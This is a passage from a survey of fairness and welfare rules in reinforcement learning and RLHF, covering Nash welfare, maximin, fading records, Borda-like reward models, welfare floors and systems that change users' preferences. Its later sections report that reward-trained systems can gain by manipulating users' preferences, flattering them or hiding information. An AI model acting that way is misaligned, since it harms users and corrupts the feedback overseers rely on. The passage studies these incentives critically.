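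Fan and colleagues' method, *Welfare Q-Learning*, aims to maximise expected welfare. Ordinary Q-learning keeps a table of estimates of the reward that will follow each action in each state. Welfare Q-Learning keeps a separate estimate for each person. Before acting, it adds these estimates to what each person has already received and chooses the action whose totals give the highest welfare.

Suppose Ann has received 6 so far and Ben 2. One action should bring Ann 4 more and Ben 2 more, and another should bring Ann 1 more and Ben 5 more. If we count only future gains, the first action is better, because the product of the gains is 8 rather than 5. If we include the past, the totals would be 10 and 4 under the first action, with a product of 40, and 7 and 7 under the second, with a product of 49, so the second action is better under this method.

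The method doesn't guarantee the best policy, partly because it calculates its estimates as if the system will ignore the past from the next step on. Fan and colleagues claim to prove that the table settles to fixed values, but their proof requires two nearly identical tables to become even closer after an update. This appears to fail when two actions are almost tied. If the estimates are 4 and 2 for one action and 2 and 4 for another, a tiny change in one estimate can switch the choice and make the estimate for Ann used in the update jump by 2. The proof therefore seems to need a further assumption.

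Welfare Q-Learning performed well in simulations. In one, a taxi that could carry one passenger at a time served several routes, each representing a different user. Welfare Q-Learning achieved the highest Nash welfare and the second-highest total. Optimising the best weighted sum gave the highest total but the lowest Nash welfare, because no set of weights made the taxi serve every route. A simpler policy that served each route for 227 steps before switching did nearly as well, although the researchers had to search for that number. Learning slowed as they added users.

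In a second simulation, the system collected gold, gems and swords. When it maximised the weighted sum, it tended to neglect swords, and when the researchers raised the value of a sword to 50, it ignored gems instead. Under Nash welfare, the mix it collected stayed about the same. This stability is the practical benefit of a rule that doesn't depend on the unit used to measure each person's wellbeing.

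Nash welfare makes sense only when nobody's total is negative. *Using soft maximin for risk averse multi-objective decision-making* (Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas, 2022) proposes a function that also handles losses. A score x above 0 counts as the natural logarithm of x + 1, while a score below 0 counts as 1 − e⁻ˣ, which falls increasingly fast as losses grow. Someone at 3 adds about 1.4 to the total, while someone at −3 subtracts about 19. On three of four tasks in simple simulated worlds, agents using this function learned faster than agents using an earlier method with fixed safety thresholds. The function requires the designer to decide what counts as 0 for each person, which is another form of the reference-point problem.

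### Choosing among policies instead of formulas

These methods require the designer to choose a welfare rule before training. *Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier* (Kim, Moondra and colleagues, 2025) studies what to do when the people affected can't agree on one. It uses a family of rules called *p-means*, which raise each person's wellbeing to the power p, average the results and then take the p-th root. With p = 1, this is the ordinary average. As p approaches 0, it becomes the geometric mean, which ranks options the same way as Nash welfare, and as p falls towards minus infinity, it approaches maximin.

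Kim and colleagues look for a *portfolio*, a small set of policies that contains a nearly optimal one for every p up to 1. Options X, Y and Z from the earlier comparison of rules show how this can work. X (10, 10, 1) has the highest average, Z (9, 8, 3.5) has the highest Nash welfare, and Y (6, 6, 6) is best for the worst-off person. If the designer keeps only Y and Z, the better of the two scores within 2.4 per cent of the best possible, whatever the value of p. Keeping only Z would lower the maximin score from 6 to 3.5.

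The algorithms have guarantees about the trade-off between accuracy, the number of policies and computing time. With a portfolio, officials or users could compare what a few policies would do to actual people, which may be easier than debating the value of p. But someone still has to choose a policy, and a small loss in the overall score can mean a large loss for one person. For example, Cara has 6 under Y and 3.5 under Z.

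### Fairness along the way

A fair final total may hide a long period of unfairness. *Remembering to Be Fair* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of sending 80,000 vaccine doses to two countries over four months. One plan sends 20,000 a month to country A for two months and then 20,000 a month to country B. Another sends 10,000 a month to each. Each country ends up with 40,000 doses under either plan, but under the first, people in country B may fall ill while they wait.

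Alamdari and colleagues therefore distinguish *long-term fairness*, assessed only at the end, from *periodic fairness*, assessed at regular intervals, and *anytime fairness*, assessed after every step. A designer can also schedule assessments around events, such as every million doses. If Ann gets the first five of the ten goods and Ben gets the last five, the final product of their totals is 25, just as it is when they alternate. But adding together the products from every turn gives 75 for the first policy and 95 for alternation.

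Scoring each check separately can't show whether unfairness balances out over time. A process that favours Ann at one check and Ben at the next gets the same scores as one that favours Ann equally at both. To distinguish them, the system has to track each person's position across the checks. For the same reason, taking turns and permanent disadvantage scored equally when a designer judged Ann and Ben's two periods separately.

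Alamdari and colleagues also prove that a fixed, finite memory is enough only if the measure of how well people are doing has a limited number of possible values and a machine with a limited number of internal states could track it. Totals that can grow without limit don't meet this condition, but a system that runs for a known number of steps can still store them.

Their algorithm, *FairQCM*, makes learning with such a memory more efficient. Suppose Ann gets a doughnut when the record shows 4 for her and 3 for Ben. Giving her a doughnut has the same physical effect whatever the record, so the system can also work out what would have happened if the record had shown 2 and 6. It learns from these imagined cases as well as the real one. Alamdari and colleagues prove that the version that uses a table eventually finds the best policy under standard conditions, such as trying every action often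 enough. The proof applies when the objective is the discounted sum of the welfare scores after each step.

A neural-network version of the system ran a simulated shop that bakes one doughnut per step for five customers, who aren't always at the counter. Over runs of 100 steps, it achieved higher Nash welfare than systems with other kinds of memory. It also did best in a lending simulation, where a bank tried to make equal numbers of loans to two groups while earning a profit of at least 10 per cent. A network that learned what to remember did fairly well in both tests. This approach may be useful when a designer doesn't know what the record should contain.

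### When the system keeps replanning

Hall and colleagues also examine systems that correct themselves using measurements instead of learning a policy by trial and error. In their example, a server divides transmitting power among three people watching videos over a wireless channel, repeatedly adjusting the power as it measures each person's frame rate. Maximising the sum of the frame rates directs power to whoever can use it most efficiently and leaves the others with too little. Maximin compensates people for poor reception, whatever its cause, until the frame rates are as equal as possible. However, this result is guaranteed only once the system settles. Someone whose video froze while the system was adjusting is not compensated afterwards, and if conditions keep changing, the same person may lose out repeatedly.

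Other controllers plan several steps ahead, carry out the first step and then plan again, a method called *model predictive control*. Hall and colleagues simulate one that shares electricity among households and applies maximin to each household's cost over the whole plan. The plan gave one household no grid energy for the first few steps and scheduled compensation for later. But the controller replaces the plan after each step, so it may postpone that compensation forever, as the agent with two objectives did when it always planned to start work tomorrow.

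In another test, they reduced the capacity of the power line to three of the households for six hours. The maximin plan spread the extra cost across everyone, but after repeated replanning, the household with the largest load behind that line paid more than it did under the utilitarian sum. The total cost for all households was 13 per cent higher under maximin than under the sum, and 4 per cent higher under Nash welfare. A controller could start each new plan from a record of the costs each household has already borne, so that earlier losses still count. Hall and colleagues allow for such records, but guaranteeing fairness over the actual sequence of decisions is still an open problem.

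### How long to remember

Kumar and Yeoh (2025), in *Past-Discounting is Key for Learning Markovian Fairness with Long Horizons*, propose letting the record fade. After each step, the system updates each person's remembered total:

new total = past discount factor × old total + latest gain

A factor of 1 gives all past gains equal weight, and a factor of 0 counts only present gains. The weight of a gain halves after about 7 steps with a factor of 0.9, and after about 69 with a factor of 0.99. If nobody can gain more than 1 per step, a person's weighted total never exceeds 10 with a factor of 0.9, so the record stays small however long the system runs.

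Kumar and Yeoh tested this with ten simulated people and two resources to give out at each step. Two of the people always gained a lot from a resource, so a system that maximised the total would have favoured them. A system with a complete record learned to share fairly in runs of up to 500 steps, but in runs of 10,000 steps it was no fairer than a system with no memory. Systems with fading records continued to learn, and a factor of 0.99 worked well for both maximin and Nash welfare.

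Kumar and Yeoh's experiment doesn't quite support their conclusion that fading is a practical necessity. They trained every system for a million steps, so those with runs of 10,000 steps had only 100 complete runs to learn from. Systems with fading records succeeded with the same amount of training, which suggests that growing totals do make learning harder for this kind of system. But instead of fading the records, a designer could store only how far each person is ahead of the person with the least, much as Alamdari and colleagues stored only how far one group was ahead of the other in their lending simulation. These gaps stay small as long as the system shares fairly, and everyone's past still counts in full.

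Whether a system should give past losses less weight over time is also an ethical question. Kumar and Yeoh cite evidence that people give less weight to distant events and become more willing to forgive. However, a system that discounts a person's old loss makes the choice to forgive on her behalf. The effect of a discount factor also depends on how often it is applied. If a system gives out meals every day, a factor of 0.99 halves the weight of a missed meal after about ten weeks. If it gives out school places once a year, the same factor takes 69 years to halve the weight of a missed place.

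A fading record can also conflict with ordinary discounting. Welfare Q-Learning applies its discount factor to the accumulated totals, so early gains count for more, whereas Kumar and Yeoh's fading record gives more weight to recent gains. Suppose Ann and Ben alternately receive a gain of 1 over ten turns, starting with Ann, and both factors are 0.9. Ann's total is 3.43 and Ben's is 3.09 under Welfare Q-Learning, and the fading record reverses these totals. Although each has received five gains, Ben is behind under Welfare Q-Learning and Ann is behind under the fading record.

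Kumar and Yeoh also warn that a system with perfect memory may overcompensate for past imbalances. Suppose Ann is the only participant for ten turns and gets a good each time, and then Ben joins. A system with perfect memory that applies maximin or Nash welfare will give Ben the next ten goods. They suggest that making Ann wait so long could be unfair, since Ben wasn't there when she received her goods. With a past discount factor of 0.9, the system will give Ben five goods before Ann gets another.

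That seems right if Ben has just moved to the area. If the system had wrongly excluded him for those ten turns, he would have a much stronger claim to catch up. The totals are the same in both cases, so no discount factor can distinguish the two. A better record would include the turns for which each person was eligible. The system could then start counting when a newcomer arrives, and fully repay anyone it had wrongly excluded.

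### Repaying a group

A record may also track groups instead of individuals. In the lending simulation, the fairness score was based on the difference between the number of loans made to group A and to group B. If group A received more loans in the past, the bank can improve its score by lending more to group B now, even if the people who get these loans are not the ones who missed out.

Suppose ten people from each group apply every year and the bank can make ten loans a year. In the first year, it wrongly gives all ten to group A. In the second year, it could compensate group B by giving its members all ten loans, or it could divide the loans equally between the groups. If the same people apply both years, compensating group B leaves everyone with one loan, while dividing the loans equally leaves five members of group A with two and five members of group B with none. A rule that favours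 equality or gives priority to the worse off, judged over people's whole lives, would therefore support compensating group B.

If the second year's applicants are all new, however, 40 people apply over the two years, and 20 of them get a loan whichever option the bank chooses. Compensating the group that missed out in the first year makes the groups equal, but it doesn't distribute loans more equally among individuals. Ten new applicants from group A get nothing, although none of them benefited from the first year's loans. A rule that is based only on each person's loans and treats everyone alike ranks the two options equally.

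The case for repayment must then need a reason other than the number of loans each person received. The earlier refusals may still be harming group B, for example if families who couldn't buy homes had less to leave to their children. In that case, giving priority to the worse off would direct help to the people affected without the bank needing a record of old loans. The refusals may also have damaged a shared good, such as the group's trust in the bank, which lending to members of the group may help restore. Or the bank may have a duty to repair the wrong it did.

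Any duty to repair falls on the bank, not on the new applicants from group A, who did nothing wrong. The bank could meet it by making extra loans from its own profits, or by tracing the people it refused. In an automated system, this would mean adding to the available resources instead of only changing how the system divides them. However, defaulting lowers a borrower's credit score in the simulation, so a bank that repaid group B by lending to people who couldn't afford the loans would improve its fairness score while making those people worse off.

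## How are many people's preferences combined when a language model is trained?

The systems in the previous section followed a welfare rule that a designer had written. Chatbot developers rarely write one. They usually rely on RLHF, which trains a single model on comparisons from many people. The training method then determines how much each person's preferences count.

### One score for everyone

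Developers first use people's choices between pairs of answers to build a *reward model*, a program that gives every answer a score. They usually assume that someone chooses the first answer with probability

1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ᵈ)

where d is the first answer's score minus the second's. This is the *Bradley–Terry model*. With equal scores, the probability is 50 per cent. A lead of 1 point raises it to 73 per cent and a lead of 5 points to 99 per cent. Finally, reinforcement learning adjusts the chatbot so that its answers score higher, while keeping it fairly close to the original model.

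The reward model gives each answer one score, regardless of who is reading it. If Ann always picks long answers and Ben always picks short ones, their choices split evenly, as they would if neither could see any difference. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) describes the reward model as representing a "mythical" user, whose preferences may match nobody's.

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term *hidden context* for anything that affects people's choices but isn't given to the reward model, such as who is choosing. Its example is a chatbot that helps American students apply to college. The company asks its customers whether they want to read about the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students pay for college. Most customers are well off and prefer other content, so the chatbot learns to say less about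 the grant. Suppose eight students in ten would each lose 1 unit of wellbeing by reading about it, and the other two would each gain 20. Including the grant would raise average wellbeing by 3.2, but eight of the ten students would vote against it.

### A hidden voting rule

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, with enough data and every pair of answers equally likely to come up, the reward model ranks answers by their *Borda count*. This is the average share of comparisons that an answer wins against the others. Suppose 60 per cent of the people comparing answers rank three of them A, B, C, and 40 per cent rank them B, C, A:

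| Answer | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

B gets the highest score, although a majority prefers A to each of the other answers. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists this among the known failures that RLHF inherits from Borda voting. It may not be a failure for wellbeing, since A is the worst answer for 40 per cent of people and B is the worst for nobody.

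The dependence on C is harder to defend. Nobody ranks C first, but without it A would beat B by 60 to 40. The rule therefore breaks Arrow's independence condition, and developers can change which answer wins by changing which answers people compare. People can also gain by misreporting their preferences. If the 60 per cent claimed to rank the answers A, C, B, B's average would fall to 40 per cent and C's would rise to 50, so A would win.

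The Borda count doesn't always lead to a poor result. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that if people's disagreements follow the same pattern for every answer, the reward model usually ranks answers by average utility. Problems arise when a few answers matter far more to some people than to others, as the grant does.

They also prove that no method can always find the ranking by average utility from comparisons like these. If the two low-income students gained only 1 unit each, including the grant would lower the average by 0.6, but the vote would still be eight to two. However, giving more weight to strong preferences could let a small group with extreme views dominate.

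Siththaranjan and colleagues suggest estimating a range of scores for each answer, so that developers can see where people disagree. They tested this on data that mixed judgements of helpfulness with judgements of harmlessness. On prompts designed to get round a chatbot's safety training, an ordinary reward model scored the harmful answer above the safe one 25 per cent of the time. Using a score near the bottom of each range reduced this to 13 per cent, while accuracy at judging helpfulness fell from 68 to 66 per cent. If the method were applied to disagreements between people, it would penalise answers that some users find very bad, which is close to maximin.

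### How much the average can suffer

Gölz and colleagues measure how much average utility a method can lose by its *distortion*, the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average the method delivers. They assume that people choose less consistently when they care less, so the data contain some information about the strength of preferences. But someone who cares five times as much isn't five times as consistent, so strong preferences still count for too little.

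Suppose utilities run from 0 to 1, and people choose by the Bradley–Terry formula with each difference in utility multiplied by β = 5. Answer A is worth 1 to a fifth of users and 0 to the rest. Every other answer is worth 0 to that fifth and 0.1 to the rest. When A is compared with another answer, the first group chooses A 99 per cent of the time and the rest choose it 38 per cent of the time, so A wins half of its comparisons overall. Every other answer also wins half, so the comparisons don't reveal that A has an average utility of 0.2 and the others only 0.08. With many answers to choose from, a method that relies on these comparisons will almost certainly pick one of the others, and so achieve only 40 per cent of the average utility it could have.

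When each person makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion much below β ÷ 2. RLHF's guarantee is weaker because its distortion can reach at least about β when β is large. If the chatbot also has to stay close to the original model, the distortion can grow exponentially with β. This exponential growth can happen if people mostly compare other answers with one that the original model almost never gives. The scores then show how well each answer did against that one, but not much about how the answers the chatbot can give compare with each other.

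An alternative called *Nash learning from human feedback* compares whole policies instead of giving each answer a score. It looks for a mix of answers that no other permitted mix would beat more than half the time. Gölz and colleagues prove that this achieves the best possible guarantee on distortion, but their results concern worst cases and don't show how much wellbeing users of real chatbots lose. Distortion depends only on average wellbeing, so it doesn't show who gains and who loses.

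### What a model does to each person

In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Si and colleagues (2026) study how each person fares. They describe answers by features, such as length, and each person's preferences by the weight that person gives each feature. An *impact vector* lists how much more or less of each feature a model delivers than one that chooses at random. To calculate it, they take each choice between two answers, subtract ½ from the probability that the model gives the first answer, and multiply the result by the first answer's features minus the second's. They then average these products over all the choices the model will face.

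Suppose half of a chatbot's choices are between a long and a short answer, and half are between including a safety warning and leaving it out. We can choose units so that the impact on length is 1 if the chatbot always gives the long answer, 0 if it chooses at random and −1 if it always gives the short one. Warnings work the same way. Nine of the ten users have the same preferences as Ann, and the tenth is Ben:

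Ann's welfare = 3 × length + 1 × warnings

Ben's welfare = −2 × length + 1 × warnings

If the chatbot always gives long answers and always includes warnings, both impacts are 1. Ann's welfare is then 4 and Ben's is −1, so Ben would be better off with a chatbot that chose at random.

Welfare is linear in the impact vector, because each extra unit of length always adds 3 for Ann and subtracts 2 for Ben. It isn't linear in the model's internal settings. If the chatbot already gives long answers 95 per cent of the time, even a large change to those settings can raise that share by at most five percentage points. A model can also get as close as the designer likes to any point between two achievable impacts. Wojtowicz and colleagues can therefore use linear programming, a standard optimisation method, to find the impact with the highest total welfare, and then work out which model settings produce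 it or come arbitrarily close.

The same approach gives a second description of RLHF, in which a model fitted to pooled comparisons has the same average impact as one that draws a labeller (someone who supplied comparisons) at random for each question and follows that person's choice. This assumes the mix of questions is the same in training and in use. If all ten users supply comparisons and always choose the answer they prefer, the chatbot gives long answers 90 per cent of the time. The impact on length is 0.8, which leaves Ann at 3.4 and Ben at −0.6. If further training makes the chatbot always give the higher-scoring answer, Ben falls back to −1.

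Following a randomly drawn person is also *strategyproof*, meaning that nobody can gain by lying about their preferences. A lie matters only when the liar is drawn, and then it produces an answer the liar likes less. RLHF shares this property when each question has only two possible answers and people always choose the one they prefer. When people are less consistent, someone can gain influence by appearing to have stronger preferences than they do. However, drawing people at random can lose almost all of the achievable welfare if a few people care intensely about something that everyone else mildly opposes.

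### Floors and public spirit

A designer can add a welfare floor, such as requiring that nobody is worse off than under a random model. Ben's welfare is at least 0 if the impact on length is at most ½, so the chatbot can give long answers up to three quarters of the time. Ann's welfare then falls to 2.5.

Wojtowicz and colleagues show that a floor gives extra weight to people who would otherwise fall below it. In the example, an extra unit of length is worth 27 to the nine users together and −2 to Ben. The weighted sum stops favouring longer answers when Ben's preferences count 13.5 times as much as anyone else's. At that weight, the sum is the same whatever the length, and the floor determines how often the chatbot gives a long answer. The extra weight of 12.5 is also the amount by which the total falls for each unit of welfare Ben gains. Raising his welfare from −1 to 0 lowers the total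 from 35 to 22.5.

Wojtowicz and colleagues' *public spirit* constraint is less strict. It allows a person to lose out, but only in proportion to what society gains:

(1 − s) × the person's loss ≤ s × the average gain

In this example, losses and gains are relative to a random model, and s is a number between 0 and 1. When s is 0, nobody may lose anything. When s is 0.1, a person may lose 1 unit for every 9 that people gain on average. With warnings always included, the rules give these results:

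| Rule | Long answers | Ann and each user like her | Ben | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest total | 100% | 4 | −1 | 3.5 |
| RLHF with consistent choices | 90% | 3.4 | −0.6 | 3 |
| Public spirit with s = 0.1 | 82% | 2.94 | −0.29 | 2.61 |
| Floor at 0 | 75% | 2.5 | 0 | 2.25 |

If s is above about 0.22, the constraint no longer protects Ben, and the chatbot always gives long answers. The designer chooses s, so Ben may have to bear a loss he would never have volunteered for.

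Wojtowicz and colleagues also consider limiting how much one person's participation harms everyone else. This limit can conflict with a floor. Each of the other users would be at 4 without Ben, but they are at 2.5 with Ben and his floor. The floor increases Ben's weight because he would otherwise be harmed, while a strict enough limit on harm to others would reduce it.

### Results for 2,387 people

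Wojtowicz and colleagues applied these rules to a dataset of more than 200,000 comparisons of chatbot answers, made by over 3,000 people in five countries. They kept the 2,387 people who had made at least 20 comparisons, described the answers by 15 features and estimated each person's preferences. They then calculated how well each rule would serve each person.

The highest-total rule, RLHF and the strategyproof random draw each left some people worse off than a random model would have. Floors removed these harms but reduced average welfare, and stricter floors reduced it more. Most of the reduction came from protecting a small number of people, as it does with Ben. The researchers chart these results but don't state how many people were harmed or how far the average fell. They didn't test the public spirit constraint on the data.

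They also compared the first three rules on choices about kidney allocation, food donations and self-driving car dilemmas. The random draw didn't produce the extreme losses that are possible in theory. In the kidney and food data, people mostly agreed on which features were good and disagreed about how much they mattered. People comparing chatbot answers often disagreed about whether a feature was good at all.

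These calculations assume that preferences are linear. Someone who likes longer answers up to a page and dislikes them after that doesn't fit the model unless the designer adds a feature for it. They also infer how strong people's preferences are from how consistently they choose. If Ann chooses carefully and Ben clicks through quickly, the model may assign Ann stronger preferences, which will then have more influence on the sum. A floor at 0 is safer in this respect, because multiplying all of Ben's weights by the same positive number doesn't change whether he is above or below it.

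The calculations also measure welfare by the answers people choose, which may not be the answers that make their lives go better. Lambert points out in *The Nature of Preferences* that preferences change over time and can depend on how the options appear on screen. People may also prefer a flattering answer that harms them later. A floor based on their choices would guarantee them answers they like, but not wellbeing. The floor also offers nothing to people whose preferences the developers never collected, even if the chatbot's answers affect them.

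### One shared model or many personal ones

MaxMin-RLHF, which Chakraborty and colleagues proposed in 2024, is meant to protect minorities. It estimates the preferences of different groups and trains the model to serve the worst-off group as well as possible. If Ben counted as a group of his own, the chatbot would choose between long and short answers at random, and everyone would be at 1. Compared with the policy that gives the highest total, Ben would gain 2 and the other nine would lose 3 each. But if the developers put him in a group with several people like Ann, his preferences would barely affect the result. Requiring only that nobody fall below 0 would protect Ben less than maximin does, although the others would lose half as much.

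Personal models could avoid this conflict. Ben would get short answers and the others long ones, all with warnings, so Ben would be at 3 and the others at 4. The average would be 3.9, higher than any shared model could achieve. But developers would need enough information about each person to build these models, and someone who has made only a few comparisons might get a model that fits badly.

A model can sometimes help a user more if it doesn't share their preferences exactly. In *Human-AI Collaboration with Misaligned Preferences*, Song, Shahkar and colleagues (2025) study systems that narrow down a list of options and leave the final choice to the user. In one example, Alice chooses between three routes and mistakes the second best for the best 10 per cent of the time. An app that shared her true ranking would show her the best two, and she could still make that mistake. If an app ranked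 the routes differently and showed her the best and the worst, she would choose the best route every time.

Song and colleagues also ask when one shared system can make every type of user better off than they would be on their own. Maximising total welfare never requires randomness, but in some cases only a partly random system benefits every type. The chatbot with a floor similarly protects Ben by giving long answers some of the time and short answers the rest.

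Personalisation works best when an answer affects only the person who asked for it. If a user would rather not read a warning about garden bonfires, a model trained only on that user's preferences would leave it out, even though the warning mainly protects the neighbours. For the same reason, a personal model may be more likely to side with its user in a quarrel. It may also leave people with fewer of the shared facts that Anderson and colleagues want to protect. But a group can benefit when its members get different advice, as the ten laboratories did when one of them tried the second treatment.

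Some decisions can't be personalised. If Ann's model would give a hospital's only kidney to Ann, and Ben's model would give it to Ben, the hospital can't follow both. It needs a rule that either combines their preferences or doesn't depend on them.

### When a language model shares things out

To test how language models divide benefits, Shi, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard*, had 20 models hand out tasks to 12 smaller ones over about 100 rounds. Each task counted as a benefit to the model that received it, like an offer of work. The recipients differed in ability, so giving most tasks to the best ones produced more correct answers for the cost.

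The researchers multiplied a measure of efficiency (correct answers per unit of cost) by a measure of equality, which was 1 if everyone got the same number of tasks and close to 0 if one recipient got nearly all of them. They compared the models with simple rules:

| Allocator | Equality | Efficiency | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give each task to whoever has had the fewest | 0.959 | 38.90 | 36.46 |
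| Choose from the recipients with the best results so far | 0.250 | 122.19 | 31.24 |
| DeepSeek-V3, the best model | 0.594 | 53.89 | 30.13 |
| Choose at random | 0.817 | 33.80 | 27.63 |
| GPT-5-High, the worst model | 0.415 | 44.26 | 17.97 |

The first two rules beat every model, and choosing at random beat 15 of the 20. Skill in conversation didn't help much. GPT-5-High ranked second on a leaderboard based on people's votes for chatbot answers but came last here.

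The results don't quite support Shi and colleagues' conclusion that most of the models have a strong utilitarian tendency. None of the models reached an efficiency of 70, while a simple rule achieved 122, so they gave up equality without getting the most output in return. Some relied too much on the recipients' initial ratings and too little on how well they were performing. The study also uses "utilitarian" to mean preferring higher output, which is different from preferring higher total wellbeing. If every task is worth the same to whoever receives it, the recipients' total wellbeing doesn't depend on who gets the tasks.

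Small changes to the instructions affected the results. When the researchers limited DeepSeek-V3 to one sentence of explanation, its equality score fell from 0.59 to 0.45. In a test of ten models, promising rewards for equal distributions or threatening penalties for unequal ones raised equality by an average of 0.08 and usually reduced efficiency. Each prompt included only the last three rounds of history, which may have made it harder for the models to share fairly over time. The study shows how models allocate tasks, but all the recipients were language models, so it does not show how people would fare.

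*Rare Diseases, Common Dilemmas* (2026) found a different tendency in 11 models given ethical dilemmas about patients with rare diseases. All favoured justice over the other three principles of medical ethics, with scores ranging from 57 per cent for Qwen3-14B to 70 per cent for DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-OSS-20B. They usually interpreted justice as giving everyone equal shares, and less often as giving more to people with greater needs. Equal shares can give the worse off too little help. If Ann needs two doses of a drug to recover and Ben would recover without any, giving them one dose each leaves Ann ill.

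## What if the system changes the people it serves?

A chatbot trained on people's choices learns what they wanted when they made those choices. If they use it every day, it may also change what they want. Someone judging the system next month may then have different preferences from when they started using it. Their earlier and later selves can disagree about how the system should treat them, much as Ann and Ben can.

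### A month of betting tips

Suppose an app chooses what Dana reads each day. She now rates a day of varied reading 6 and a day of betting tips 4, so by her current ratings, switching to tips would leave her 2 points a day worse off. After a month of tips, she would rate varied reading 3 and tips 9, so by her new ratings, switching back would leave her 6 points a day worse off. She would choose varied reading now and tips a month later, and she would be right about what she likes both times.

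If the ratings measured pleasure, a hedonist could settle the matter by adding them up. This is harder for a desire theorist, because people want different things before and after the system changes them.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) extends the Markov decision process to cover such cases. It includes the person's preferences, beliefs and emotions in the state, so the system's actions can change them. The extended model lets the app predict how Dana will rate tips next month, but doesn't determine whose rating should count.

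Suppose a month of tips changes Dana for good, while varied reading leaves her as she is. Over 90 days, the totals depend on which preferences the app uses to score each day:

| Preferences used to score each day | Varied reading | Betting tips |
|---|---|---|
| Dana's at the start | 540 | 360 |
| Dana's on that day | 540 | 660 |
| Dana's at the end | 540 | 810 |

### Initial, current or final preferences

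Scoring each day by Dana's current preferences rewards the app for changing her, though it seems natural to use the preferences of the person living through that day. Tips score worse than varied reading at first but overtake it after day 50. Carroll and colleagues prove a general version of this for a person with two possible sets of preferences and a one-way change between them. If the person's average score after the change would be higher than any they could have without it, a system that plans far enough ahead will cause the change. They argue that recommendation systems trained by reinforcement learning on clicks have roughly this objective, because each click reflects what the user wants at that moment.

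Using final preferences strengthens the incentive, because the earlier Dana's bad month no longer counts against the tips. The usual argument for this standard, that people judge best in hindsight, assumes the system hasn't influenced their hindsight. Carroll and colleagues think RLHF for language models often resembles this standard, since people rate an answer after reading it. A model can then score well by flattering them or hiding information.

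Dana's initial preferences favour varied reading, but they are only the preferences she had when the company happened to ask. If she installed the app after a month of tips from somewhere else, it would keep showing her tips and, if she began to lose interest in them, try to restore that interest. Asking her again every few months wouldn't necessarily help, because by then she might want to keep the preferences she had developed. A therapy chatbot could have the same fault if it learned a client's preferences while he still endorsed unhealthy ways of thinking.

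Serving someone's initial preferences can even lead them to stop holding those preferences. In an example that Carroll and colleagues adapt from Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy. His assistant encourages him, and he becomes a poet and finds he hates it. The assistant keeps encouraging him because it still scores his life by his original ambition.

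A designer could use the preferences Dana would have after careful reflection, or with her biases corrected. This standard is only as good as the designer's judgement about what reflection would lead to, and that judgement can't be derived from the numbers. If we replace betting tips with piano practice and varied reading with television, the same figures describe someone who dislikes practising at first and comes to love it. Many people would want the app to encourage her. Carroll and colleagues make the same point by giving one of their examples a different story while keeping the mathematics the same.

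### Trying not to influence anyone

An app that planned only one day ahead would choose varied reading, because 6 is more than 4. But Carroll and colleagues point out that planning over a short period also favours clickbait, because it leaves out the trust that the recommendations lose later.

The app could instead score each day by the preferences Dana would have had without it, or rule out any policy that changes how her preferences develop. Both approaches require knowing how her preferences would have developed without the app. A ban on influence would also stop a tutor or a therapy chatbot from doing its job.

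Carroll and colleagues propose allowing a policy only if every set of preferences the person could come to have rates it at least as highly as having no system at all. Among the policies that pass, the system chooses one that it can't improve by one set of preferences without making it worse by another. In Dana's case, the result depends on what she would do without the app:

- If she would read nothing and rate that 0, both varied reading and tips pass, and the rule doesn't choose between them.
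- If she would read a newspaper that the earlier Dana rates 5 and the later Dana rates 3, the app may show tips on up to half of the days. More than that would take the earlier Dana's average below 5.
- If she would read just as widely by herself, the rule excludes tips altogether.

When people's possible preferences conflict sharply, the only policy that passes may be to do nothing. Carroll and colleagues conclude that designers will sometimes have to either be too cautious or make a contestable judgement about which influence is acceptable.

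### Giving every self some weight

The philosopher Richard Pettigrew came to this problem after years of wondering whether to adopt a child. He expected that becoming a parent would change what he valued. *Choosing for Changing Selves* (Pettigrew, 2018) argues that a person facing such a decision should treat her past, present and future selves as a group and use a weighted average of their values.

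If the earlier Dana has a share w of the weight and the later Dana has the rest, the two options score

varied reading: 6w + 3(1 − w) = 3 + 3w

tips: 4w + 9(1 − w) = 9 − 5w

Tips score higher overall unless the earlier Dana has more than three quarters of the weight. This assumes that a 9 for the later Dana is comparable with a 6 for the earlier one. If we rescale each self's ratings to run from 0 to 1, reading and tips tie when the weights are equal. Comparing Dana's earlier and later selves therefore raises the same problems as comparing Ann with Ben.

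It is also unclear who belongs to the group. The Dana who loves tips will exist only if the app shows them to her. It seems odd to give her a say in whether she comes to exist, but ignoring her would mean that nobody should ever consider who they will become. Dana would at least be satisfied afterwards with either choice, but Pettigrew also describes cases where a person would regret both. Cheragh, for example, is deciding whether to write a novel. If she writes it, her literary standards will rise so much that she will think the novel a failure and wish she hadn't bothered. If she doesn't, she will keep her present standards, know that the novel would have met them, and wish she had written it.

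One possible way to tell welcome influence from unwelcome is to ask whether the person wanted to change. In Pettigrew's example, Giang values seriousness and thinks joking is a waste of time, but he would like to value frivolity a little more. If spending time with a light-hearted friend changes his tastes, he wanted that change. Many piano students also want to learn to enjoy playing, whereas Dana may have no wish to love betting. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their model can't directly express such preferences about preferences. Relying on them would also let the earlier self decide, even though she may not know what she is missing.

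Pettigrew writes about how a person should choose for herself. A company that chooses for Dana has less right than she does to decide how much each of her selves counts, especially if it earns more from the self who bets.

The problem also arises for groups. Parkes and Procaccia held that an organisation shouldn't choose an option if all its members currently prefer another. Kulkarni and Neth disagree in *Social Choice with Changing Preferences*, because a choice that everyone dislikes now may lead to a much better future. This is a reasonable argument for roadworks, which are disruptive now but improve the roads later. But in their model, the state consists only of people's utilities for the available options, so a choice can raise later scores only by changing what people want. If everyone in a town had Dana's preferences, a system that added up current ratings over 90 days would show them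 all betting tips, even though they would all rather read something else.

### Four weeks with a friendlier chatbot

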